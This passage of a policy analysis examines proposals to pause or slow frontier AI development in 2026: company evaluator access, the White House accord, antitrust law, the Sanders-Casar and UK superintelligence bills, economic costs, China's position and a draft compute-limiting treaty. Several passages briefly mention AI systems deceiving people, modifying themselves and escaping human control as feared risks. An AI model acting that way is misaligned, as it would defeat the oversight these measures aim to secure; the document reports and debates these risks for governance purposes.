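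In the first step, each frontier company gives outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this step, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. A company can take this step alone, and doing so makes its later promises easier for rivals to believe.

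In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how this might work. If a model could break into computer systems at a given success rate, for example, it would have to pass certain alignment tests before its developer could go further. Companies might also limit how much compute they use, how they structure training runs, or their use of AI to improve AI. The third step would extend coordination to authoritarian governments.

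Other company heads answered within hours. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let evaluators in too. Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

None of them agreed to a particular limit. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new abilities back from the public. Holding them back would reduce misuse by customers but do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the companies. Each company would also keep the lead it was racing for.

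The leaders also disagreed about who should oversee AI development. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (July 2026) compared their preferences. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body under government oversight, with voluntary reviews at first. Altman preferred an American-led international forum that would certify companies and countries.

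### The Accord and Altman's limits

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee this work. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended without signing.

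Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does provide outside auditors and a regular meeting, both of which a joint halt would need. Its weakness is that each company picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, so one company cannot easily compare a rival's results with its own. On 3 December the White House gave the six companies until the end of the month to hire their auditors, according to Reuters, and promised minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January.

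Altman was less willing to compromise in private. According to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, he told staff in October that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while waiting for everyone to agree. He described three ways to govern superintelligence: an international inspectorate, a merger of the main laboratories, or one company so far ahead that it could stop the rest. He preferred the first and opposed the third. A merger would end the race between the companies that joined, but would also concentrate power and raise a much larger competition problem than a pause would.

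The same article says OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hoped to launch a frontier AI standards body around the end of the year. They were still arguing over whether it should test models itself or leave the testing to others.

On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in pretraining, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and these limits can rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also propose that a company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before it passes each capability threshold. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the model. Amodei's plan focuses more on the speed of progress, while this one limits how capable a model may become.

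The essay suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI decided to publish its progress on this measure, although rivals could learn from it.

A shared number would make an agreement much easier to write, but perplexity mostly reflects pretraining. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so its perplexity could not have shown that only GLM-5.3 would have serious hacking skills. Companies would also have to measure perplexity on the same secret text, in the same way, for the figures to be comparable. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, publishing such figures without an agreed limit could make the race more dangerous.

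### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually apply a "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. They condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or "per se", including those in which competitors simply agree to limit output. A promise by rival companies to stop developing products looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

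A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust law if they agree to pause. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, and the Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward an AI pause, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product. But a company that relied on that reasoning could face years of litigation and triple damages. The features that make a pause credible, such as commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, would also be the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

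In the example above, if the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent and the rival halts, a company's payoff is 2 higher from halting than from racing. If the expected legal cost of a joint halt were greater than 2, racing would again be the better choice and the prisoner's dilemma would return.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies to it as acceptance. The case seems weak because the executives endorsed an idea without settling how much anyone would slow down. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep future statements vague, which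 makes coordination harder.

Amodei had written that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By early October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

Officials were unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption for AI companies. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law allowed work on safety, and he offered to meet with any frontier laboratory. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, agreed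 that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for one and said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different activities. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 policy statement reassures companies that share technical information about cyber threats. The statement does not settle whether companies may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. So Lehane and Kanter can be right that companies may discuss safety, while Felstead is also right that a binding joint pause is risky.

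The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance, and companies can already ask it to review a specific plan in advance. No exemption had come by mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether one was needed. Guidance would help with federal enforcers but would not bind state attorneys general or stop private lawsuits. A law requiring every company to stop at a given threshold would be more reliable, because companies do not conspire by obeying a statute.

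### Whether the leaders are protecting their lead

Critics suspect that the companies want to use safety to keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that nobody can sell generic versions.

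After David Sacks accused him of wanting a licensing office for AI, Amodei wrote in an August reply that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" and that Anthropic tries very hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies down (Fortune, 2026). Leaders usually have the most to lose from a halt at the frontier, since smaller companies can keep working until they catch up.

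But different limits affect followers differently. Under a fixed limit on capability, a company six months behind reaches the limit six months later, and the leader's advantage disappears. If everyone works at half speed, the follower stays as far behind in capability and needs twelve months to reach the leader's current level. Audits and security rules cost a large company a smaller share of its income than a small one, unless the rules apply only above a high threshold. By this reasoning, Altman's limits on capability would protect the leaders less than a uniform speed limit would, provided the capability limits stay fixed long enough for others to catch up.

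Critics would be right to be suspicious of an exemption that covered only the current leading companies, because those companies could decide together when to resume and could also agree on prices or customers. Government observers, published minutes, a fixed expiry date and a seat at the talks for smaller developers would reduce that danger.

The companies' lobbying is some evidence of what they want. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, points out that OpenAI tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios. OpenAI may have had reasonable objections to those bills, but compulsory audits would also bind its rivals, and OpenAI has since complained that it makes safety decisions without knowing what standards those rivals follow.

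## Halting development by national law

A national law can make every company in a country stop on the same day, which promises and talks between companies did not achieve in 2026. Legislators have to define what the law prohibits, which systems it covers, who enforces it and the penalties for breaking it. Members of the US Congress and the British Parliament introduced several such bills in 2026, but none has become law.

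### A permanent ban and a pause

On 23 September 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would ban building or deploying such systems. It would also pause work on less capable systems whose training takes at least 10^25 operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

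The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence in under three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from 3 September, included systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released Astra the same day, and Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning, so the first definition could have outlawed Astra, which had just gone on sale.

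The later wording probably leaves Astra out, but it would be hard to apply. Suppose regulators test a model on 100 kinds of work, and it beats an average person at 80 of them and the best specialists at 30. It is superintelligent compared with average people but not compared with specialists, so a court would need to know which people the law means. It would be even harder to prove that a system could disempower humanity, because nobody can safely test that. Evaluators would have to infer it from narrower abilities such as hacking, and experts would disagree about what those abilities show.

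The limit on operations is much easier to enforce. A developer knows before training roughly how many operations a run will take, and inspectors can check that estimate against the number of chips and how long they run. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for hardware a few years old, 100,000 chips reach 10^25 operations in about three days. The pause would therefore cover almost any serious run by a leading company. It would cover fewer of these runs as training methods improved, unless lawmakers lowered the limit.

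### Traits that today's models already have

The bill's broadest provision covers "precursor" traits, meaning any that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six listed traits. These include the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, and the ability to get past restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, and modify its own functions.

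Reason argues that the precursor clause would outlaw models already in use, and the sponsors' description of those models supports this. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, says today's models can hack into computers and automate research that builds smarter AI. The capacity for deception is even more common, since almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie on request. Casar correctly told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, since the pause has a size limit. Read literally, however, the precursor clause would take many current products off the market.

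The word "possess" extends the ban to private people. Anyone who has downloaded GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model with strong hacking capabilities, might possess a banned system. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that individuals with no link to an AI company could go to prison for reckless violations, which in criminal law generally means knowingly taking a serious risk. Prosecutors would presumably not charge hobbyists, but then the text of the law would be a poor guide to what people may do.

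The sponsors have a partial answer, because the department could order a developer to modify a dangerous system instead of disabling it. A company might then keep its model by removing the forbidden trait. That could work for knowledge of pathogens, which developers can try to leave out of the training data. It is much less promising for AI research, which depends on the same programming and math skills that customers pay for.

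In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" targeting only recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract Republican votes. Reason points out that the existing bill uses that term once and never defines it. Legislators drafting a narrower bill would have to draw a line somewhere between a tool that finishes a programmer's line of code and a system that designs its own successor, and companies already use AI in many ways that fall between the two.

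### The enforcer and the penalties

Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the new department. The company would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before release. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so the bill provides for deletion as well as a halt.

Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty". They could lose their authorisation to operate, and the government could seize assets and intellectual property connected with the violation.

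An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, relied on fines. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to CongressDocket, ten times the limit in the Sanders-Casar bill. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* explains that developers would have to disclose a system's data, weights and design to a federal evaluation programme before releasing it. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Over a year, the minimum comes to $365 million, or about 0.03 per cent of the $1.1 trillion at which forecasters valued Anthropic in the summer. A company could treat that as a business expense, which it could not do with an executive's prison sentence.

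The length of the Sanders-Casar pause would depend heavily on the president, who would nominate the department's head. A president who opposed the pause could appoint people willing to write lenient rules quickly, while one who disliked the industry could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. Even a government that wanted to end the pause would need time, because the AI department would have to hire many of its experts away from companies that pay them far more. The Department of Homeland Security took over most of its agencies about three months after Congress created it in 2002, but those agencies already had staff and rules.

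### Stopping the buildings instead

Sanders had already tried a more indirect approach. On 25 March 2026 he introduced a bill, previously announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, to stop the construction of data centres. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would forbid anyone to start building, continue building or upgrade an AI data centre. A site counts if it draws more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power per server rack. A site of any size also counts if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term the bill does not define.

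Large buildings with their own power connections are hard to hide, so inspectors could check for new construction far more easily than for a forbidden ability in a model. But a site of just under 20 megawatts could run about 14,000 of the chips in the earlier example, at 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, and perform 10^25 operations in about three weeks. A company could therefore train a model large enough to fall under the Sanders-Casar pause in a building below the power limit, unless a court decided that this was AI "at scale", a phrase that is left undefined.

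The bill would not stop companies from training new models in the data centres they already have. Better methods would let them get more from the same chips each year, so the bill would slow development rather than halt it. The bill also contains no penalty for illegal building. The energy secretary could demand documents, inspect sites and refuse future permits, but would probably have to go to court to stop work on a site whose owner ignored the law.

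The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws providing for federal approval of AI products, protecting jobs, sharing the wealth from AI, preventing higher electricity bills and environmental harm, giving communities a veto, ending subsidies and creating union jobs. One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. These conditions give people with quite different complaints a reason to support the bill, but they also mean that solving the safety problem would not be enough to restart construction.

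To keep construction from moving abroad, the bill would ban exports of chips for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Congress has not yet passed the laws to be used for comparison, so hardly any country, including close allies, could qualify at first. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites Hassabis and Amodei as open to slowing down. Both men had made this conditional on other countries doing the same, but the American moratorium would begin whether or not others followed. congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* shows no progress on the bill since the day it was introduced.

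| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI Data Center Moratorium Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits; for a time, other advanced development | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Releasing advanced AI without disclosing how it works |
| Threshold | 10^25 operations for the pause | 20 megawatts with dense or liquid-cooled servers, or AI "at scale" | More than 10^26 operations |
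| Enforcer | New Department of AI | Energy secretary; commerce secretary for exports | Federal evaluation programme |
| Penalty | Up to 20 years in prison; loss of authorisation and assets | None stated | At least $1 million a day |
| Status | In committee | In committee | In committee |

### A British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons in September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it and also advised on the Sanders-Casar bill, according to Mynet's Turkish-language report *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. The definition in Sobel's bill, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, covers a system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities".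 The bill does not compare AI with human intelligence.

This definition avoids arguments about which human tasks to count, but "circumvent" is broad. A model that can break into a ministry's computers and keep officials from doing their jobs might qualify, even if it is mediocre at everything else. Regulators would also have to judge what a system could do to the state, and they could only guess for a system nobody has built yet. Prevention would therefore depend on another part of the bill, which lets the government monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources and inputs that could contribute to superintelligence.

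*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government replied that it was not the right approach. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave 13 November as the date of the bill's next debate and described the bill as unlikely to get much further. A British ban would at least affect Google DeepMind, a leading developer with its headquarters in London, but its parent company could respond by moving the work to California.

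### Trump and the new Congress

President Trump would have to sign an American ban, unless two-thirds of both chambers of Congress voted to override his veto. In July 2026 he suggested further controls on AI development, Semafor reported, but by 14 September he was calling fears of extinction a hoax. On 22 September, the day before Sanders introduced his bill, Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He appears to have meant AI in general, which he had begun to call "super intelligence".

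A week later he signed the voluntary accord with six companies, and on 4 October he announced a government "Super Intelligence Force". In early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His tone had softened since September, but he opposed binding rules almost as firmly as before.

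Other governments have not pressed him to go further. Forkast reports that at the start of September, all G20 members endorsed principles that advise against creating new regulators just for AI. The Sanders-Casar bill would create such a regulator.

Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. The sponsors had said their bill should be a top priority if that happened. They will have to introduce it again, because unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets in January. A majority lets Democrats hold hearings and bring a bill to a vote, but overriding a veto would take 67 senators, including many Republicans.

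Democrats do not agree on a ban either. In late November four senators responded to Axios's report that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their strongest models could not be released safely. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, collects their demands:

- Mark Kelly of Arizona wanted safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies immediately.
- Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to leave the matter until next year.
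- Chris Van Hollen of Maryland said that Congress must step up.
- Sanders alone called for a pause in advanced AI development.

Anthropic agreed in September to admit outside evaluators, and Kelly's demand would make this compulsory. Such oversight has some support in both parties, which makes a law on inspections considerably more likely than a ban. Ten House members, Republicans and Democrats, asked their leaders in September to speed up pending bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

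Some people who fear advanced AI oppose the Sanders-Casar bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, objects to a permanent ban by one country, but he could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting several years, and wants a federal AI agency. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Several employees of AI companies, however, endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks an "existential catastrophe" is the most likely result of the present course.

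Marcus's objection to permanence is easier to answer than his objection to acting alone. A later majority in Congress could repeal even a permanent ban. The sponsors could also adopt the conditions for lifting a ban that the Future of Life Institute set out in its 2025 statement.

### Polls, surveys and ballots

The institute released a poll with that statement in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety reported that about two in three American adults thought nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe and controllable. That result includes both people who never want superintelligence and people who would accept it after proof of safety. Marcus could agree with the poll's wording and still oppose the bill. A question about a permanent ban that applied only to the United States would probably get less support, because such a ban would leave other countries free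 to continue and would stay in force even after proof of safety. The poll's sponsor was also campaigning for a prohibition, and the fieldwork took place before the events that changed the debate in 2026.

Experts' answers depend on wording too. In the 2023 survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent favoured a pause in response to "sufficiently dangerous" abilities. That phrase more or less means dangerous enough to justify a pause, so the result does not show how many would have judged Mythos or Astra dangerous enough.

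In a larger survey from 2026, MIT researchers asked 272 experts about 24 categories of AI risk, Semafor reports. For 18 of the categories, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome before 2030 above 10 per cent. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale harm. A very bad cyberattack might cost $100 billion without killing anyone, so the survey is better evidence that experts expect serious damage than that they expect mass death. It did not ask whether governments should impose a halt.

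According to a count cited by Landes, voters decided roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in November and passed about 33 restrictive ones. These votes are weak evidence of what people think about AI models, because voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. Even someone who uses ChatGPT every day may not want a data centre next door. Communities facing a new project are also more likely to hold such a vote, so the results don't represent the country and may leave out people who are terrified of superintelligence but live where nobody plans to build a data centre. Still, if enough places refuse permission, they could slow the growth of computing power, even if they don't intend to affect AI research.

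### What a halt would cost

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so a halt would not waste all of it. The first four companies together planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026.

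The effect on the American economy has been smaller than these sums suggest. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November that building data centres had raised US output by only about 0.3 per cent, because most of the money goes on imports. The gain was about 0.6 per cent including the accompanying stock market boom, or about $180 billion a year in an economy of roughly $30 trillion. US output fell by about 2.5 per cent in 2009, so losing the whole gain would reduce output by about a quarter as much. A panic could cost more, since falling share prices and unpaid debts would also hurt firms that have nothing to do with AI.

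The two Sanders bills would impose these costs differently. The data-centre moratorium would stop construction at once, including on half-finished sites. The pause on advanced AI would leave data centres in place but halt much of the computing they do. Companies could use much of their current training capacity to serve customers instead, but they might have to cut prices to fill it.

Companies would also keep some revenue if the law let them continue selling existing models. That revenue would probably decline, because customers pay extra for a model that is better than the free ones. Open-weight developers outside the United States could keep improving their models, and since they trail by less than a year, an American company would soon lose much of its advantage. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a six-week delay, but that is weak evidence of how investors would react to a halt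 with no end date.

A halt is still possible despite these obstacles. Governments accepted much larger losses in the spring of 2020, when US output fell by about 8 per cent in one quarter, partly because officials had ordered businesses to close. But people could see the pandemic killing patients, whereas the worst harms from AI are forecasts. Legislators would have to impose definite economic losses to prevent a disaster that might never happen, and some of the richest companies in the world would oppose them. Waiting for clearer evidence would make this harder, because the four companies already plan about 80 per cent more capital spending in 2026 than in 2025.

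## Stopping across borders and checking that others have stopped

A national law binds only the companies its government can reach. An American halt could stop all five companies competing at the frontier, but developers in China, some months behind them, could continue and take the lead.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is very simple and almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. He could not see how anyone would convince those countries to stop, because AI is worth so much to their economies and armies and the means of enforcement are so weak. A halt by the democracies would then mostly change who builds superintelligence first.

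AI's value to governments is hard to dispute, but governments could build the enforcement that is missing. Amodei moved some way towards this view in September. In the third step of his plan, the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking the problem of verifying compliance seriously. In November he described this step more narrowly, saying the United States should seek coordination with China on safety but keep its export controls. He still thinks a complete stop is infeasible, but he no longer assumes that China would refuse every limit. His dispute with supporters of a halt is therefore now partly about how much China would accept and how well anyone could check its compliance.

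### What China has said and agreed to

The Chinese government says publicly that AI could escape control. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, asked on 15 September about American researchers' warnings, called for countries to strengthen safeguards promptly to prevent AI from "getting out of control" and for the United Nations to play the main role, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The day before, Chinese authorities had released the third version of their AI safety framework. On 3 November, ifeng reported, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards could cover training as well as release, and a halt would have to apply to training.

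China has also made some modest agreements with the United States. At a September summit in Washington, Xi Jinping and President Trump set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) both report these steps. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent said before the next meeting, in Shenzhen, that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the leaders met there on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always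 Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump spoke the next day of "joint guardrails".

*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on the difficulties of governing AI worldwide, went further than any of these statements. It appeared in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. 青原 warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not expect and even threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, cites the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

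The essay calls for faster and better coordinated governance, but it does not ask anyone to slow down. It criticizes "individual countries" for repeatedly imposing export controls and for forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. Other Chinese commentators are openly suspicious of the American debate. *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who told China's *Global Times* that the American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running." American officials make much the same accusation about China.

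China's leaders are known to want AI to stay under human control and to dislike export controls, and they have agreed to talk and to report incidents. They neither offered a halt nor ruled one out in these statements, so whether they would accept one can only be inferred. Trump has described China's position in two opposite ways. Before the Washington summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After the summit he told reporters that the Chinese "want to stop our progress". Xinhua's short account of the summit supports neither version.

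It is easy for a country to speak in favour of restraint, especially when it is behind. Beijing would reveal much more about its intentions by how it answered a request to let inspectors into its data centres. Trump has shown no wish to make that request, which would bring Chinese inspectors to American data centres in return. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said after the summit, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. American secrecy is therefore as much of an obstacle to a verified halt as Chinese secrecy.

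### Whether China would race on alone

Several analysts doubt that China is in the kind of AI race Americans fear. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the belief that China would press on if America slowed down "complete BS". The Atlantic Council's *It’s time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* describes a contest over how societies work and make decisions, rather than a race to build one superweapon, and emphasises China's focus on applying AI in factories, surveillance, the armed forces and science. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), by Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman, also starts from the two countries' different strategies.

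A government that cares most about applications would lose less from a halt on new training, since its factories could keep using existing models. But China's leading developers are working on stronger models. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies expect human-level AI but do not yet take superintelligence seriously. If so, they have less reason both to race for a decisive lead and to fear what they are building.

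Beijing could probably restrain China's AI companies if it wanted to. In July, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reported that China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and available only to approved users, partly for fear that the United States would use them to attack Chinese networks. The Chinese government already reviews AI systems before release to control what they produce, and it can block a release. Officials could build on that system to monitor training, though they would need new powers and staff.

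How much China could do alone depends on its chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about 75 per cent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had identified was in the United States and about 15 per cent in China. This estimate counts chips by location, so those that Chinese companies rent abroad fall under other countries' shares. The gap between the leading developers is wider. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the top American companies have roughly 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, including rented chips. That advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese developers recover around half of that lead by learning from American models.

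If a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months, and each of its four doublings is worth the same, American companies that gave up half their compute would lose about three months of their lead. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down considerably without an agreement and probably stay ahead. The United States could also hold finished models back for longer, which would leave Chinese developers with less to learn from.

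A complete halt is harder to sustain alone. The American lead of six or seven months, or perhaps nine counting unreleased models, would disappear during the halt. Chinese developers would then have to advance without a leader to follow and with far fewer chips, so they would probably slow down, though nobody knows by how much. The American government could use those months to seek a deal and let its companies resume if none was reached. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) accepts the idea of pacing but says the United States must get serious about ensuring that China shows restraint in return.

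### A draft treaty

The most detailed plan for a worldwide halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under the plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of a council that could change the rules. The halt would last until researchers had solved the critical problems of control, which might take decades.

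The treaty would sort training runs by the total number of operations they use:

- Runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would be free of control.

The treaty's upper limit on training compute is a tenth of the level at which the Sanders-Casar pause would begin. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much compute as the treaty would allow, so training it again would be illegal, although people could keep using it. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and setting it too high could be a fatal mistake.

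The coalition would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to monitored sites and check that the chips there were running existing models or doing permitted training.

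Limits on compute would not stay effective if training methods kept improving, so the treaty would also restrict research that advances frontier AI or could defeat the inspections. Scher and colleagues want these restrictions to be narrow and compare them to existing controls on nuclear and chemical weapons research. They may be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a new training method can begin as a few lines of mathematics, and a method that reduces the compute needed to train a medical model may do the same for a frontier model.

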